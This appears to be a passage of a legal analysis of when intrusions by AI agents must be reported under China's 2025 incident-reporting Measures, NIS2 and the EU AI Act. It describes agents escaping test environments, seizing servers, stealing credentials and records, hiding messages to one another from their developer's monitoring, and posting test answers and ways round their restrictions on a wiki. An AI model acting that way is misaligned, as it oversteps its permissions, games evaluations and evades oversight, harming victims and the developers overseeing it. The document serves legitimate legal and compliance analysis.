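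Chinese lawyers seem to have written little on the question. Most law firm guides to the Measures date from autumn 2025 and were written with hackers and outages in mind. Li's *Agent Accountability in the Real World* (2026), written for the Chinese arm of the security company Orange Cyberdefense, discusses responsibility for agents in light of the July 2026 intrusion. Miyake's *AI エージェントは、なぜ実在企業へ侵入したのか* (2026), a law firm newsletter, covers such intrusions under Japan's laws on unauthorised access, companies and personal information. The answers for China have to come mainly from the wording of the rules.

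The table applies only the 2025 Measures to five cases. "Text" marks an answer that the wording settles, "inference" marks an answer that requires a step of reasoning beyond the wording, and "CAC" marks a point that only the regulator could decide.

| Case | Victim operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer's agents enter a Chinese platform | Must report a relatively major incident (text) | Probably no duty (inference, CAC) |
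| Agents run abroad enter a Chinese network | Must report a relatively major incident (text) | No duty without a network or service in China (text); otherwise probably none (inference) |
| Agents run in China enter a foreign network | No duty without a network or service in China (text) | Probably no duty (inference) |
| Agents cross limits inside their developer's own network | The developer is the victim operator | Must report a relatively major incident (text); how to measure the harm is unclear (CAC) |
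| Someone stops the intrusion before it does harm | No duty (text); unclear if the agent got in (CAC) | No duty (inference) |

### A platform that loses 1.2 million people's records

Suppose a Chinese shopping platform finds at 02:00 on 3 March that an intruder has copied the records of 1.2 million customers. The intruder is an AI agent that a Chinese developer was testing, but the platform doesn't know that. The authorities have not designated the platform as critical information infrastructure.

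The platform must first grade the incident. A leak of one million citizens' personal information is relatively major and a leak of 10 million is major, so this one is relatively major. The annex's thresholds are based on the number of people affected, so a leak of 1.2 million order records belonging to 400,000 customers would not reach the relatively major threshold. An ordinary operator must report to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, in this case by 06:00. If the platform were critical information infrastructure, it would have to report to its sector's protection department and the police by 03:00.

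The platform would be wise to treat the agent's copying as a "leak". That label is disputable, since the records might be sitting unread in the developer's test logs, but the platform cannot know that at 02:00. Morgan Lewis's translation of the annex also mentions stolen personal information in its general description of this level.

AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025), a law firm's guide, translates the online report form, with asterisks that presumably mark compulsory fields. By 06:00 the platform would have to enter its name and location, the incident's type and level, the system affected, a short account of events, the harm, the measures taken, and the name, organisation and mobile number of the person reporting. The field for the cause has no asterisk, and the form allows 72 hours after the first report to assess it. A platform that filed at 06:00 on 3 March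 would therefore have until 06:00 on 6 March.

The example assumes that the four hours start at 02:00, when the platform discovers the theft. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025), a law firm's guide, also counts from discovery, but Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) counts from the incident's occurrence. If the agent had copied the records at 21:00 the previous evening, counting from the occurrence would put the deadline at 01:00, an hour before the platform discovered the theft.

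A slow count of the records would cause more trouble in practice. Suppose the platform confirms the intrusion at 02:00 but needs until 09:00 to count the people affected. Since time spent grading appears to count towards the four hours, the deadline is probably still 06:00, three hours before the platform knows the incident is reportable. It could file a provisional grade by then and correct it later. Only the CAC could decide whether to punish a platform that waited for the count.

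The platform must meet its duties to the police and under the data laws at the same time. If it finishes its response on 20 March, it must send the cyberspace office a full summary by 19 April.

### The same intrusion with 200,000 people's records

If the agent copied 200,000 people's records, interrupted nothing and cost the platform CNY 300,000, the incident would probably count as general, because both figures are below the thresholds of one million people and CNY 5 million. Most law firms would see no duty to report it under the 2025 Measures.

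AnJie Broad found in September 2025 that the online reporting platform offered only the three higher incident levels, which supports the view that general incidents need not be reported. But the firm saw no explicit exemption in the Measures and suggests that cautious companies report general incidents until the CAC gives further guidance. The form that JETRO reproduced in February 2026 has a box for general incidents, so the CAC may have changed the form or use two versions.

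| Duty | 1.2 million people | 200,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| First report to the provincial cyberspace office | By 06:00 | Probably none |
| Full summary to the same office | Within 30 days of finishing the response | Probably none |
| Report to the police on suspicion of unlawful activity | Promptly | Promptly |
| Notice to the authorities under the Personal Information Protection Law | Yes, with no fixed hours | Yes, with no fixed hours |
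| Notice to customers under the same law | Yes, unless the platform effectively prevents harm | Yes, unless the platform effectively prevents harm |
| Report of a data security incident under the Data Security Law | Promptly | Promptly |
| Report under MIIT's emergency plan, if it covers the platform | Immediately, if at least 100,000 people lost sensitive information | Immediately, if at least 100,000 people lost sensitive information |

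Cutting the leak to a sixth of its size therefore removes the fixed deadline but leaves most of the other duties in place. The authorities might learn more about the cause from the first notice of the smaller leak, because the Personal Information Protection Law requires a notice to include the cause. However, a platform that had not yet identified the intruder could report little more than that someone had gained access with a stolen password.

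### Whether the developer must report harm to someone else's network

The developer in this example also runs networks in China, so it is a network operator under the 2025 Measures. Whether it must report depends on whether an "incident" includes harm its agents do to another operator's network.

On a broad reading, an incident can involve harm to systems other than the reporting operator's own. The CAC's answers to journalists, which the news site Huanqiu also carried, define an incident as an event that harms "networks and information systems" or the data and applications in them, without requiring that these belong to the operator reporting it. The annex likewise counts leaked records and financial losses without specifying whose they must be. China Law Library's translation adds a requirement that network service providers maintain the networks or data, but the CAC's answers and the law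 firms' translations contain no such phrase. The requirement would not settle the question, because the platform is also a network service provider.

The purpose of the Measures also favours the broad reading. The CAC wants early reports to limit damage, and reports under Article 7 should cover the attack path and possible attackers. The developer has the best evidence on both. The form has separate sections for the entity where the incident occurred and the reporter's organisation, so the CAC evidently expects some reports from outsiders.

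On the narrow reading, an operator reports only harm to its own network. The form's first section concerns the "entity where the incident occurred", which in this example is the platform. Under Article 7, the report also covers how the operator has preserved the scene and what measures it has taken, and a developer can't do either on someone else's servers. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, places the duty to report in the same sentence as duties to activate an emergency plan and adopt remedial measures. An operator would normally do all three for a network it controls. Article 29 of the same law separately bans intrusions into "others' networks" and does not require the intruder to report them.

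Article 5 of the Measures is perhaps the best evidence for the narrow reading. It requires operators to make their maintenance and security contractors tell them about incidents. Many of these contractors are network operators themselves, so if every operator had to report any harm it knew of, they would already have to report to the CAC and the clause would add much less. Article 6 also supports the narrow reading, since it only encourages outsiders to report. So does the typical incident CMS describes, in which hackers break into a company's network and release its customers' information.

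The narrow reading is stronger. The broad one would also require reports from a hosting company whose rented server relayed the attack and a telecoms company that noticed it passing through. The CAC could have chosen a duty that wide, but it would probably have used clearer words, especially in a document that ranks too low to create new obligations by itself. Geopolitechs' *China's top cyber regulator is planning to request companies in China*, a translation of the 2023 draft, has very similar wording on which operators must report. The CAC therefore chose that wording well before the July 2026 intrusion and probably did not consider a developer in this position.

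### When the developer's own network is harmed too

Even on the narrow reading, a developer could have to report if its agent damaged the developer's systems while escaping them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's servers to reach the internet. A Chinese developer in that position would have an incident on its own network, and whether it had to report would then depend on how serious the incident was.

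If the developer counts only the harm on its own side, the incident would probably be classed as general. If it counts the whole chain of events, the platform's 1.2 million leaked records make the incident relatively major, and the developer must report it within four hours. The annex does not rule out either method.

The Nanchang credit centre case gives some support for counting the whole chain. In the police account, the harm fell mainly on the people who received the gambling texts, yet the police faulted the centre for not reporting. The case is weak evidence, though, because the police did not explain how they graded the incident.

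This argument would not apply to a developer whose agents already had internet access. According to Trend Micro's *OpenAI・Hugging Faceインシデントの内幕* (2026), models from the US developer Anthropic entered three organisations' production systems from a misconfigured test environment that was connected to the open internet, so they did not have to break anything at Anthropic to get out. If a Chinese developer made the same mistake, the case that it must report would be weaker than if its agents had escaped from a sandbox, although the victims would be no better off.

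### What the Ministry of State Security expects

China's Ministry of State Security has criticised a developer for staying silent about an intrusion by AI agents, but it did not cite a legal duty. Its notice, published on 17 September, is carried in Xinhua's *劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛”，竟然是AI干的！* (2026). The notice concerns agents linked to OpenAI that took over DseWiki, a German programmers' wiki, in May and June 2026. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages on the wiki, sharing test answers and ways to get around their restrictions.

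The ministry wrote that the companies involved had records of the abnormal behaviour within weeks but did not promptly publish the details or warn others. It blamed this failure for a similar incident on another foreign platform a few months later. It called the failure 瞒报, a term Chinese officials use for withholding a required report.

The notice suggests that Chinese officials would expect a domestic developer to come forward. But it does not show that the 2025 Measures would require this, because the ministry does not administer those Measures and the events it described happened abroad. The ministry advises people who see an agent overstep its permissions to stop the agent, keep the traces and contain the risk, but does not tell them to report it to anyone.

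The wiki episode would also be hard to classify. Anyone could edit the site, so the agents may not have needed unauthorised access, and the ministry observed that agents can set up such channels without the usual signs of an attack.

### Police reports when no person intended a crime

Woo and Chen describe Article 4's duty to involve the police as covering suspected criminal offences, but AnJie Broad and Bird & Bird both translate the wording as "illegal or criminal activities". On that wording, the duty is easier to apply to agents, because a victim must report an unlawful intrusion to the police even if it turns out that nobody committed a crime.

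Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law prohibits intrusion whether or not it is criminal, and Article 66 sets police penalties for conduct that "does not constitute a crime". A company can be fined CNY 100,000 to 1 million, and the managers and staff directly responsible face up to five days' detention, or up to 15 days in more serious cases. People who receive police penalties for violating Article 29 may not work in cybersecurity management or key network operations for five years.

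Article 29 does not mention intent. A developer could argue that it did not "engage in" an intrusion it never ordered, and that it was not at fault. That defence would be fairly strong after a first, unforeseeable escape but much weaker after several warnings. Article 29 also bans supplying programs "specifically used" for intrusion, but a general-purpose agent does not fit that description well.

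A criminal case would be harder to bring. China's Criminal Law punishes negligence only where a provision expressly allows it, and its main offence of intruding into computer systems requires intent. An agent cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to show that a person or company had that intent. However, intent in Chinese law includes knowingly letting a harmful result happen, so prosecutors could argue that managers acted with intent if they had watched agents break out repeatedly and kept the test running. Chinese courts do not appear to have ruled on such a case.

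The victim platform does not have to resolve any of this before it calls the police. It would have grounds to report a suspected violation of Article 29 even if the developer had told it that the agent acted alone.

### Other ways the authorities could learn of the developer's role

A developer that also maintains the victim's systems may have to notify the victim under the contract that Article 5 requires. Morgan Lewis translates the clause as covering incidents that the supplier discovers "during monitoring". If the developer found the intrusion in the logs of an unrelated test, it could argue that the clause does not apply. A company that wants to be told about such cases should therefore ask for wider wording in its contract.

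Chinese investigators can also demand information. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies when they investigate crimes or protect national security. Under Article 58, provincial authorities may summon the head of an operator for an interview after a security incident. But the authorities would first need a reason to suspect that developer, and the victim's report might contain only an unfamiliar server address.

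An employee of the developer could supply that reason. Article 15 gives any person or organisation the right to report acts that endanger cybersecurity, and requires the authorities to keep informants' details secret and protect their rights. An engineer could use this right even if the company had no duty to report.

A developer that admitted the intrusion could face police penalties. The platform might also sue, because Article 75 makes violators liable in civil law for harm to others. But Mondaq's *China Tightens Cybersecurity Law* lists reporting misconduct "that regulators were unaware of" and meaningful cooperation with an investigation among the grounds for lighter penalties, which favours confessing quickly. A developer that waited until the platform had reported the theft might still get credit for identifying the culprit, at the authorities' discretion.

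### Agents run abroad that enter a Chinese network

The Chinese platform's duties stay the same if the agents run on servers abroad. The 2025 Measures do not exempt attacks from abroad, and the platform may not know where the intruder is based when it reports. The platform would find the later investigation harder, because Chinese police cannot easily obtain logs from a foreign developer.

A foreign developer has no duty under the 2025 Measures unless it builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. Morgan Lewis notes that foreign companies offering online services in China are covered. But under the narrow reading, a developer that sold a translation app in Shanghai and tested agents in Texas would still not have to report an intrusion by those agents, because the Chinese network they harmed belonged to someone else.

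China claims much wider power to punish foreign developers than to make them report. Under Article 77 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, foreign parties can be liable even if they did not harm critical information infrastructure. The Library of Congress explains that the old law also made them liable only for grave consequences, but the amended law requires such consequences only for sanctions such as freezing assets. An agent that copied a small customer list from an ordinary Chinese company could therefore expose its developer to liability.

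Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* points to similar clauses on overseas actors in the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 2 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations also provides for liability when data processing abroad harms China's national security, the public interest, or the lawful rights of its citizens and organisations. A developer whose agent copied Chinese files to a foreign server could fall under that article if the agent's copying counts as the developer's processing.

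Lawmakers probably wrote Article 77 with deliberate attackers in mind. The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners says regulators could use it to punish, for example, hacker groups, foreign governments' cyber units and private firms working with them. The firm suggests that China could put such organisations on its unreliable entity list, which brings economic sanctions for the organisation and travel bans for its executives. A developer that lost control of a test does not fit these examples, but Article 77 does not expressly require intent, and how regulators apply it could depend as much on politics as on its wording.

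CSET explains in a translator's note that Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan also count as outside the territory for this purpose. A Hong Kong laboratory whose agent entered a network in Shenzhen would therefore be in much the same position as one in California.

### Agents run in China that enter a foreign network

If agents run in China break into a hospital in Germany that has no business in China, the hospital has no duty under the 2025 Measures and would look to its own country's law. But a foreign victim that provides online services in China could have to report if it lost the records of 1.2 million Chinese citizens. It would report to the cyberspace office of the province where it is located. If the company has no Chinese office, only the CAC could say which province that is.

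The Chinese developer is clearly a network operator in China. But an incident must also have a negative impact on the state, society or the economy, which in a Chinese regulation presumably means China's. An intrusion into a German hospital would not normally have that effect. Even on the broad reading, the developer would probably have nothing to report unless the agents had also damaged its own network or the intrusion had serious consequences in China.

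The intrusion could still be illegal in China. Article 2 of the Cybersecurity Law covers the use of networks within China, and Article 29's ban on entering "others' networks" does not specify where those networks must be. Chinese police could therefore penalise the developer even though it had no duty to report the intrusion.

The developer may tell the hospital what its agents did, subject to other Chinese rules on sending data abroad. But if the agents got in through an undisclosed flaw in another company's software, China's 2021 vulnerability rules would prohibit the developer from giving the hospital details of that flaw.

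### Agents that stay inside the developer's network

When agents break limits only inside the developer's own network, the developer is the victim operator, so under both readings it must report the incident if the harm is relatively major. The Interim Measures on generative AI exclude internal tests, but the 2025 Measures do not, and they define incidents to include those caused by software defects and failures.

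Few intrusions caused by AI agents would reach the reporting threshold. Agents took control of a group of OpenAI's machines on 19 July 2026, but the company described no public outage or large leak of personal information. A Chinese developer in the same situation would probably grade the incident as "general" and not report it outside the company.

An agent-caused intrusion would most likely become reportable through financial loss, for which the threshold is CNY 5 million. Suppose a developer has to shut down 2,000 rented processors, each costing CNY 20 an hour, while it removes the agents' access. The idle processors would cost CNY 960,000 a day, so the loss would pass the threshold during the sixth day. The CAC would have to decide whether rent for idle processors counts as a direct loss. If it does not, the same intrusion might never become reportable.

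The annex also covers outages in "important networks and information systems" that significantly affect how they work. The CAC would also have to decide whether a leading AI company's research computers count as important. The company could argue that nobody outside the company depends on them, but officials who regard advanced AI as strategic might disagree.

The developer is unlikely to have violated Article 29, since the network was its own. It might still have breached its general duty under Article 23 to protect its network if its isolation was weak. If the machines held customers' records, the developer would also have to report a possible data leak, whatever the agents were trying to do.

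### An intrusion stopped before it does harm

An agent that fails to get past a platform's login page has not caused an incident. Under Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law, the platform must deal promptly with the risk but does not have to report it.

It is less clear whether a platform must report an intrusion if it ejects the agent before the agent copies or changes anything. The platform could argue that the intrusion did no harm. But Article 76 of the Cybersecurity Law defines cybersecurity partly as the ability to prevent intrusions and protect the secrecy of data, so a regulator could regard the entry itself as harm. The dispute would rarely affect the four-hour deadline, since such an intrusion would almost certainly be a general incident at most.

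A platform that stops an intrusion may still have to report a possible leak of personal information if missing logs leave it unable to show what the agent read. With good records, it could rule out a leak and avoid reporting.

Suppose a developer's monitoring system ends a test just as an agent is about to use a stolen password at a hospital. The hospital has suffered no harm and may never learn of the attempt. The developer has no duty to report under the 2025 Measures, although it might have one under the product rules if the agent is on sale and its behaviour counts as a security defect. It could also report voluntarily, and the official form's category of "latent security risks" would fit well.

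### When a developer discovers an intrusion

Sometimes only the developer's records reveal an intrusion. According to Miyake, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. It found three cases, across six runs, in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' production systems. Trend Micro reports that the affected organisations had not detected the activity.

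If those organisations had been Chinese, their reporting deadlines would have started only when Anthropic told them, because until then they were unaware of any incident. The developer can therefore control whether and when the victim's duty begins, though it probably has no duty of its own to tell the victim or the CAC.

Under the broad reading, or where its own network was harmed, the developer would also have a deadline. Because the 2025 Measures do not define awareness, that deadline could start when an employee reads the logs or when someone understands what they mean, which can be much later. Trend Micro notes that in all three Anthropic cases, Claude mistook the real systems for part of a simulation. An employee reading the logs could easily have made the same mistake.

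OpenAI's experience also raises the question of whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline. Zhang (2026), in *今日视点丨AI智能体入侵“抱抱脸”事件调查报告提示，人工智能发展应敲响安防警钟*, cites Wired's reporting that OpenAI noticed around 26 May that its agents were leaving messages for one another. The leaders responsible for monitoring and responding to incidents still did not know of this channel on 6 July. A Chinese regulator that treated any employee's knowledge as the company's would start the deadline weeks earlier than one that counted only what those leaders knew.

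The four-hour limit would also have left little time after the alarm. A deadline running from OpenAI's decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July would have ended at 16:03, before responders began stopping the test runs and a day before the company linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. By 16:03, OpenAI could have reported a problem inside its own network but could not have named the outside victim. Zhang reports that OpenAI now plans a 24-hour response system that notifies relevant staff within 30 minutes of a serious finding. With a similar system, a Chinese developer would have at least three and a half hours left to grade the incident and file a report.

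A Chinese developer that leaves its logs unread to avoid the reporting deadline still risks a fine. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to monitor their networks, record incidents and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Failing to do so carries the same fines as failing to report. But operators may lawfully delete these logs after six months, so if a developer found an intrusion in its archives after eight months, the victim might no longer have the logs that would show what the agent took.

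## European Union reporting duties under NIS2 and the AI Act

Two European Union laws could require an intrusion caused by an AI agent to be reported. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for important sectors, places the duty on the organisation whose services are affected, much as the 2025 Measures do in China. The AI Act places a duty on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and OpenAI has already reported the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 under it. Lawyers disagree on whether that duty covers a model that escapes from an internal test.

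### Who reports under NIS2, and when

NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, applies to "essential" and "important" entities in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. Both groups have the same duty to report, but essential entities face closer supervision. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, to be covered an entity must be of a type listed in the directive's annexes, be at least medium-sized and provide services or operate in the EU. An organisation with 50 or more employees is usually large enough.

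NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The definition does not depend on cause or intent, so it covers an intrusion by an AI agent. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the entity, or considerable damage to other people or organisations. Because potential harm counts, an agent that gains wide access but does no damage may still cause a significant incident.

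The European Union's *Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022) requires the entity to report to its national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another competent authority. Where appropriate, the entity must also tell customers whose service may be harmed.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the entity suspects unlawful or malicious acts, and whether other countries could be affected |
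| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, with technical traces of the intrusion if available |
| Final report | One month after the notification | A detailed description, the likely root cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border effects |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the entity sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of finishing its response. Hugging Face cut off the last agents on 13 July and learned on 20 July whose they were. On a similar timetable, a European victim would have sent its 72-hour notification before learning that nobody had ordered the attack, but could have explained this in its final report.

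Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), cloud companies, data centres and certain other digital businesses become "aware" of a significant incident when, after an initial assessment, they have "a reasonable degree of certainty" that it has occurred. They must make that assessment promptly if a customer, an authority or a journalist alerts them to a possible incident. If a developer told a cloud company that its agents had been inside the company's network, the 24 hours would start once the company had checked the claim and was reasonably sure of it.

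NIS2 binds companies through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 17 October 2024. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 states that they had not fully done so, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. In a state without such a law, a private company would normally have no NIS2 duty, because a directive by itself cannot impose obligations on private parties. The implementing regulation applies directly across the EU, but it sets out security measures and specifies which incidents are significant. The duty to report still comes from national law. For cloud companies and most of the other digital businesses the regulation covers, that is the law of the member state where they have their main EU establishment.

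### Thresholds for cloud, data centre and platform providers

The implementing regulation replaces the directive's general wording with a closed list of criteria for the businesses it covers. Meeting any one of them makes an incident significant. These apply to all of the businesses:

- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower
- theft of the company's trade secrets
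- a death, or considerable damage to someone's health
- successful, "suspectedly malicious" and unauthorised access that could cause severe operational disruption

For the first three, it is enough that the incident could have caused the harm. The regulation adds criteria for each type of service. In the table, "the user threshold" means more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

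| Event | Cloud services | Data centres | Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service completely unavailable | More than 30 minutes | Any length of time | Any length of time, above the user threshold |
| Service limited | More than 1 hour, above the user threshold | More than 1 hour | Any length of time, above the user threshold |
| Data compromised by a suspectedly malicious action | Any amount | Any amount | Any amount |
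| Data compromised, whatever the cause | Above the user threshold | No separate criterion | Above the user threshold |
| Physical access compromised | No separate criterion | Any case | No separate criterion |

A company that cannot count the affected users must use its estimate of the highest possible number. Under the regulation, direct losses include lost revenue and the costs of forensic investigators, overtime, legal advice and compensation to customers, but not fines or later security improvements.

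Suppose an agent copies one customer's files from a cloud company with 40,000 EU users. The company spends €300,000 on investigators, €120,000 on overtime and €90,000 on compensation. One customer is far below the user threshold of 2,000, but the total of €510,000 exceeds the financial limit, so the incident is significant even if nobody suspects malice. For a smaller company with a turnover of €8 million, the limit would be €400,000.

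Two or more minor incidents within six months also count together if they share an apparent root cause and their combined losses pass the financial limit. This rule could apply if agents from the same test entered one company several times through the same weak password.

### Whether access by an undirected agent is "suspectedly malicious"

The rules are strictest for "suspectedly malicious" actions, which must be reported if they compromise any amount of data. Whether an intrusion by an agent that nobody told to break in counts as suspectedly malicious depends partly on when the victim learns what happened.

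At first, the company reporting the incident only has to suspect malice, and stolen passwords and copied files will almost always give it good reason to. Hugging Face was still writing of an "attacker" three days after it locked the agents out. A European cloud company with the same evidence would have had to send its early warning, even though the agents had acted without instructions.

The case is harder if the developer calls within hours and proves that its agent acted alone. Malice ordinarily implies a wish to do harm, which nobody at the developer had. The regulation's example of suspectedly malicious access is a "cyber threat actor" that hides in a network to disrupt services later, which also suggests a purpose. The directive adds to the doubt because its early warning must state whether the entity suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". The Commission could have used that wider phrase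 in the regulation, but it kept only "malicious".

A regulator could answer that an action may be malicious in itself. An agent that steals credentials, gains administrator rights and covers its tracks is behaving as an attacker would, and the victim faces the same danger whatever the agent's goal. That reading better serves the purpose of early warnings, but the text does not require it, and no court appears to have ruled on the point.

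The victim of a serious intrusion often doesn't need to settle whether it was malicious. In July the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. If these contained trade secrets, a company covered by the regulation would have had to report the theft whether or not the intrusion was malicious. The question matters most when an intrusion is small and a developer admits to it at once, for example when an agent reads a few customer files and leaves. If malice is ruled out before the cloud company is certain enough to count as "aware" of the incident, the company may have nothing to report under NIS2.

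### Whether NIS2 covers model-sharing platforms and developers

NIS2 has no category for AI companies. A platform for sharing AI models could qualify as a cloud computing service, which the European Commission's *Article 7 Significant incidents with regard to cloud computing service providers* (2024) defines as on-demand, remote access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A platform that rents out processors to run models fits this definition well. Storage is also a computing resource, but a platform that only stores files fits less clearly. Some platforms might dispute whether they are social networks or marketplaces instead, but the criteria for compromised data would be nearly the same in those categories.

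It is harder to tell whether NIS2 covers AI developers. It does not list training or testing models as services, but a developer might qualify through its other activities. Selling remote access to models on its own computing clusters resembles a cloud service, and offering a chatbot that searches the web resembles a search engine. NIS2 also covers research organisations, meaning bodies whose primary goal is applied research or development for commercial use. An AI laboratory could meet that definition, though one that earns most of its money from subscriptions would have grounds to dispute that this is its primary goal.

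Even a developer covered by NIS2 would probably not have to report harm its agents did to somebody else, because Article 23 concerns incidents that significantly affect the reporting entity's own services. Suppose a developer runs a search engine, and its agents escape from a test and stop production at a German machine builder for a day, while the search engine keeps working. The incident could meet the directive's general definition of a significant incident, which includes considerable damage to others, but it did not affect the developer's own service.

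The closed list leads to the same result, because the financial loss must fall on "the relevant entity" and the stolen trade secrets must belong to it. Deaths and injuries are the exception, since the regulation does not limit them to the entity's own staff or customers. The directive's clause on damage to others was probably meant for people who depend on a failed service, such as patients whose hospital loses its records. The machine builder would have its own duty to report if it was large enough, but the developer, which alone has the agents' logs, would not.

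### The AI Act's duty on developers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 study, counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

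The Article 55 duty covers only providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, as copied by the Future of Life Institute, records its lead drafters' assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. A smaller company whose agent broke into a hospital would have no duty under Article 55 unless it also provided such a model.

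A serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving it, "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms. DLA Piper (2025) lists them: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm need not fall on the developer or its customers. The AI Act can therefore apply to a developer that NIS2 does not cover, because NIS2 duties depend on whose service suffered, while under Article 55 it is enough that the developer's model helped to cause the harm.

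The Code of Practice, which providers may sign to help show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Each deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model itself | 5 days |
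| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the developer reasonably suspects that its model was a cause. After the initial report, signatories send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. OpenAI, which signed the Code, linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, so a five-day limit would have ended on 25 July.

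According to the Code's recitals, information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer notices the incident. Signatories therefore agree to keep records before anything goes wrong. They also accept that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make engineers slightly less reluctant to describe an escape. The Commission published a template for the reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

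Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how severe an intrusion must be to require a report. The Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches, so an intrusion has to fall under another category, such as harm to property or fundamental rights. The Code covers cybersecurity breaches, but only "serious" ones, and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. A developer could therefore accept the five-day deadline and still decide that copying a few datasets did not trigger it.

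Under Article 73 of the Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, will have a separate duty to report to national authorities. A general-purpose coding agent would not usually count as high-risk. Commentators in Tech Policy Press criticised the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single AI system fails on a single occasion. The draft does not cover Article 55 (European Commission, 2025), but the same criticism would apply there if the AI Office took the same approach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, so the attack would have been difficult to describe properly on a form with room for one faulty system.

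### Whether the duty covers models under test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they are placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how these provisions apply when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems, and that some lawmakers and lawyers have asked whether the Act needs updating.

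Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the July intrusion involved both a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased research model. OpenAI's duty under Article 55 was fairly clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the exemption is hard to apply to a model already on sale, but few of the agents ran on that model. If OpenAI had used only the research model, it would have had a much better argument that Article 55 did not apply.

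The Act's exemption for testing arguably does not cover an agent that attacks a real company, either because the agent is no longer in a test or because it is being tested in the real world. The first argument is more persuasive. The second is weak because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the attack. A recital to the Act also expects a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and development normally comes before release. But a recital cannot override an exemption in the articles, and neither can the Code, although its signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's development. The lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) consider testing outside the Act's reach.

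Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, because the exemption could remove the duty to report for tests of unreleased models with safeguards off, where an agent is most likely to break out.

### What developers have reported so far

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office but not two other episodes, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. One was the takeover of DseWiki, the German programmers' wiki. The other involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempts and that the agents had used the registry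 for harmless tasks and to fetch public information.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. That reading is defensible for the wiki, since the site was open to anyone and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, also found that the Code's deadlines do not cover that kind of event. When asked about the wiki, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent an incident report (*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, The Brussels Times, 2026), but he was probably referring to the one about Hugging Face.

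The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these insufficient.

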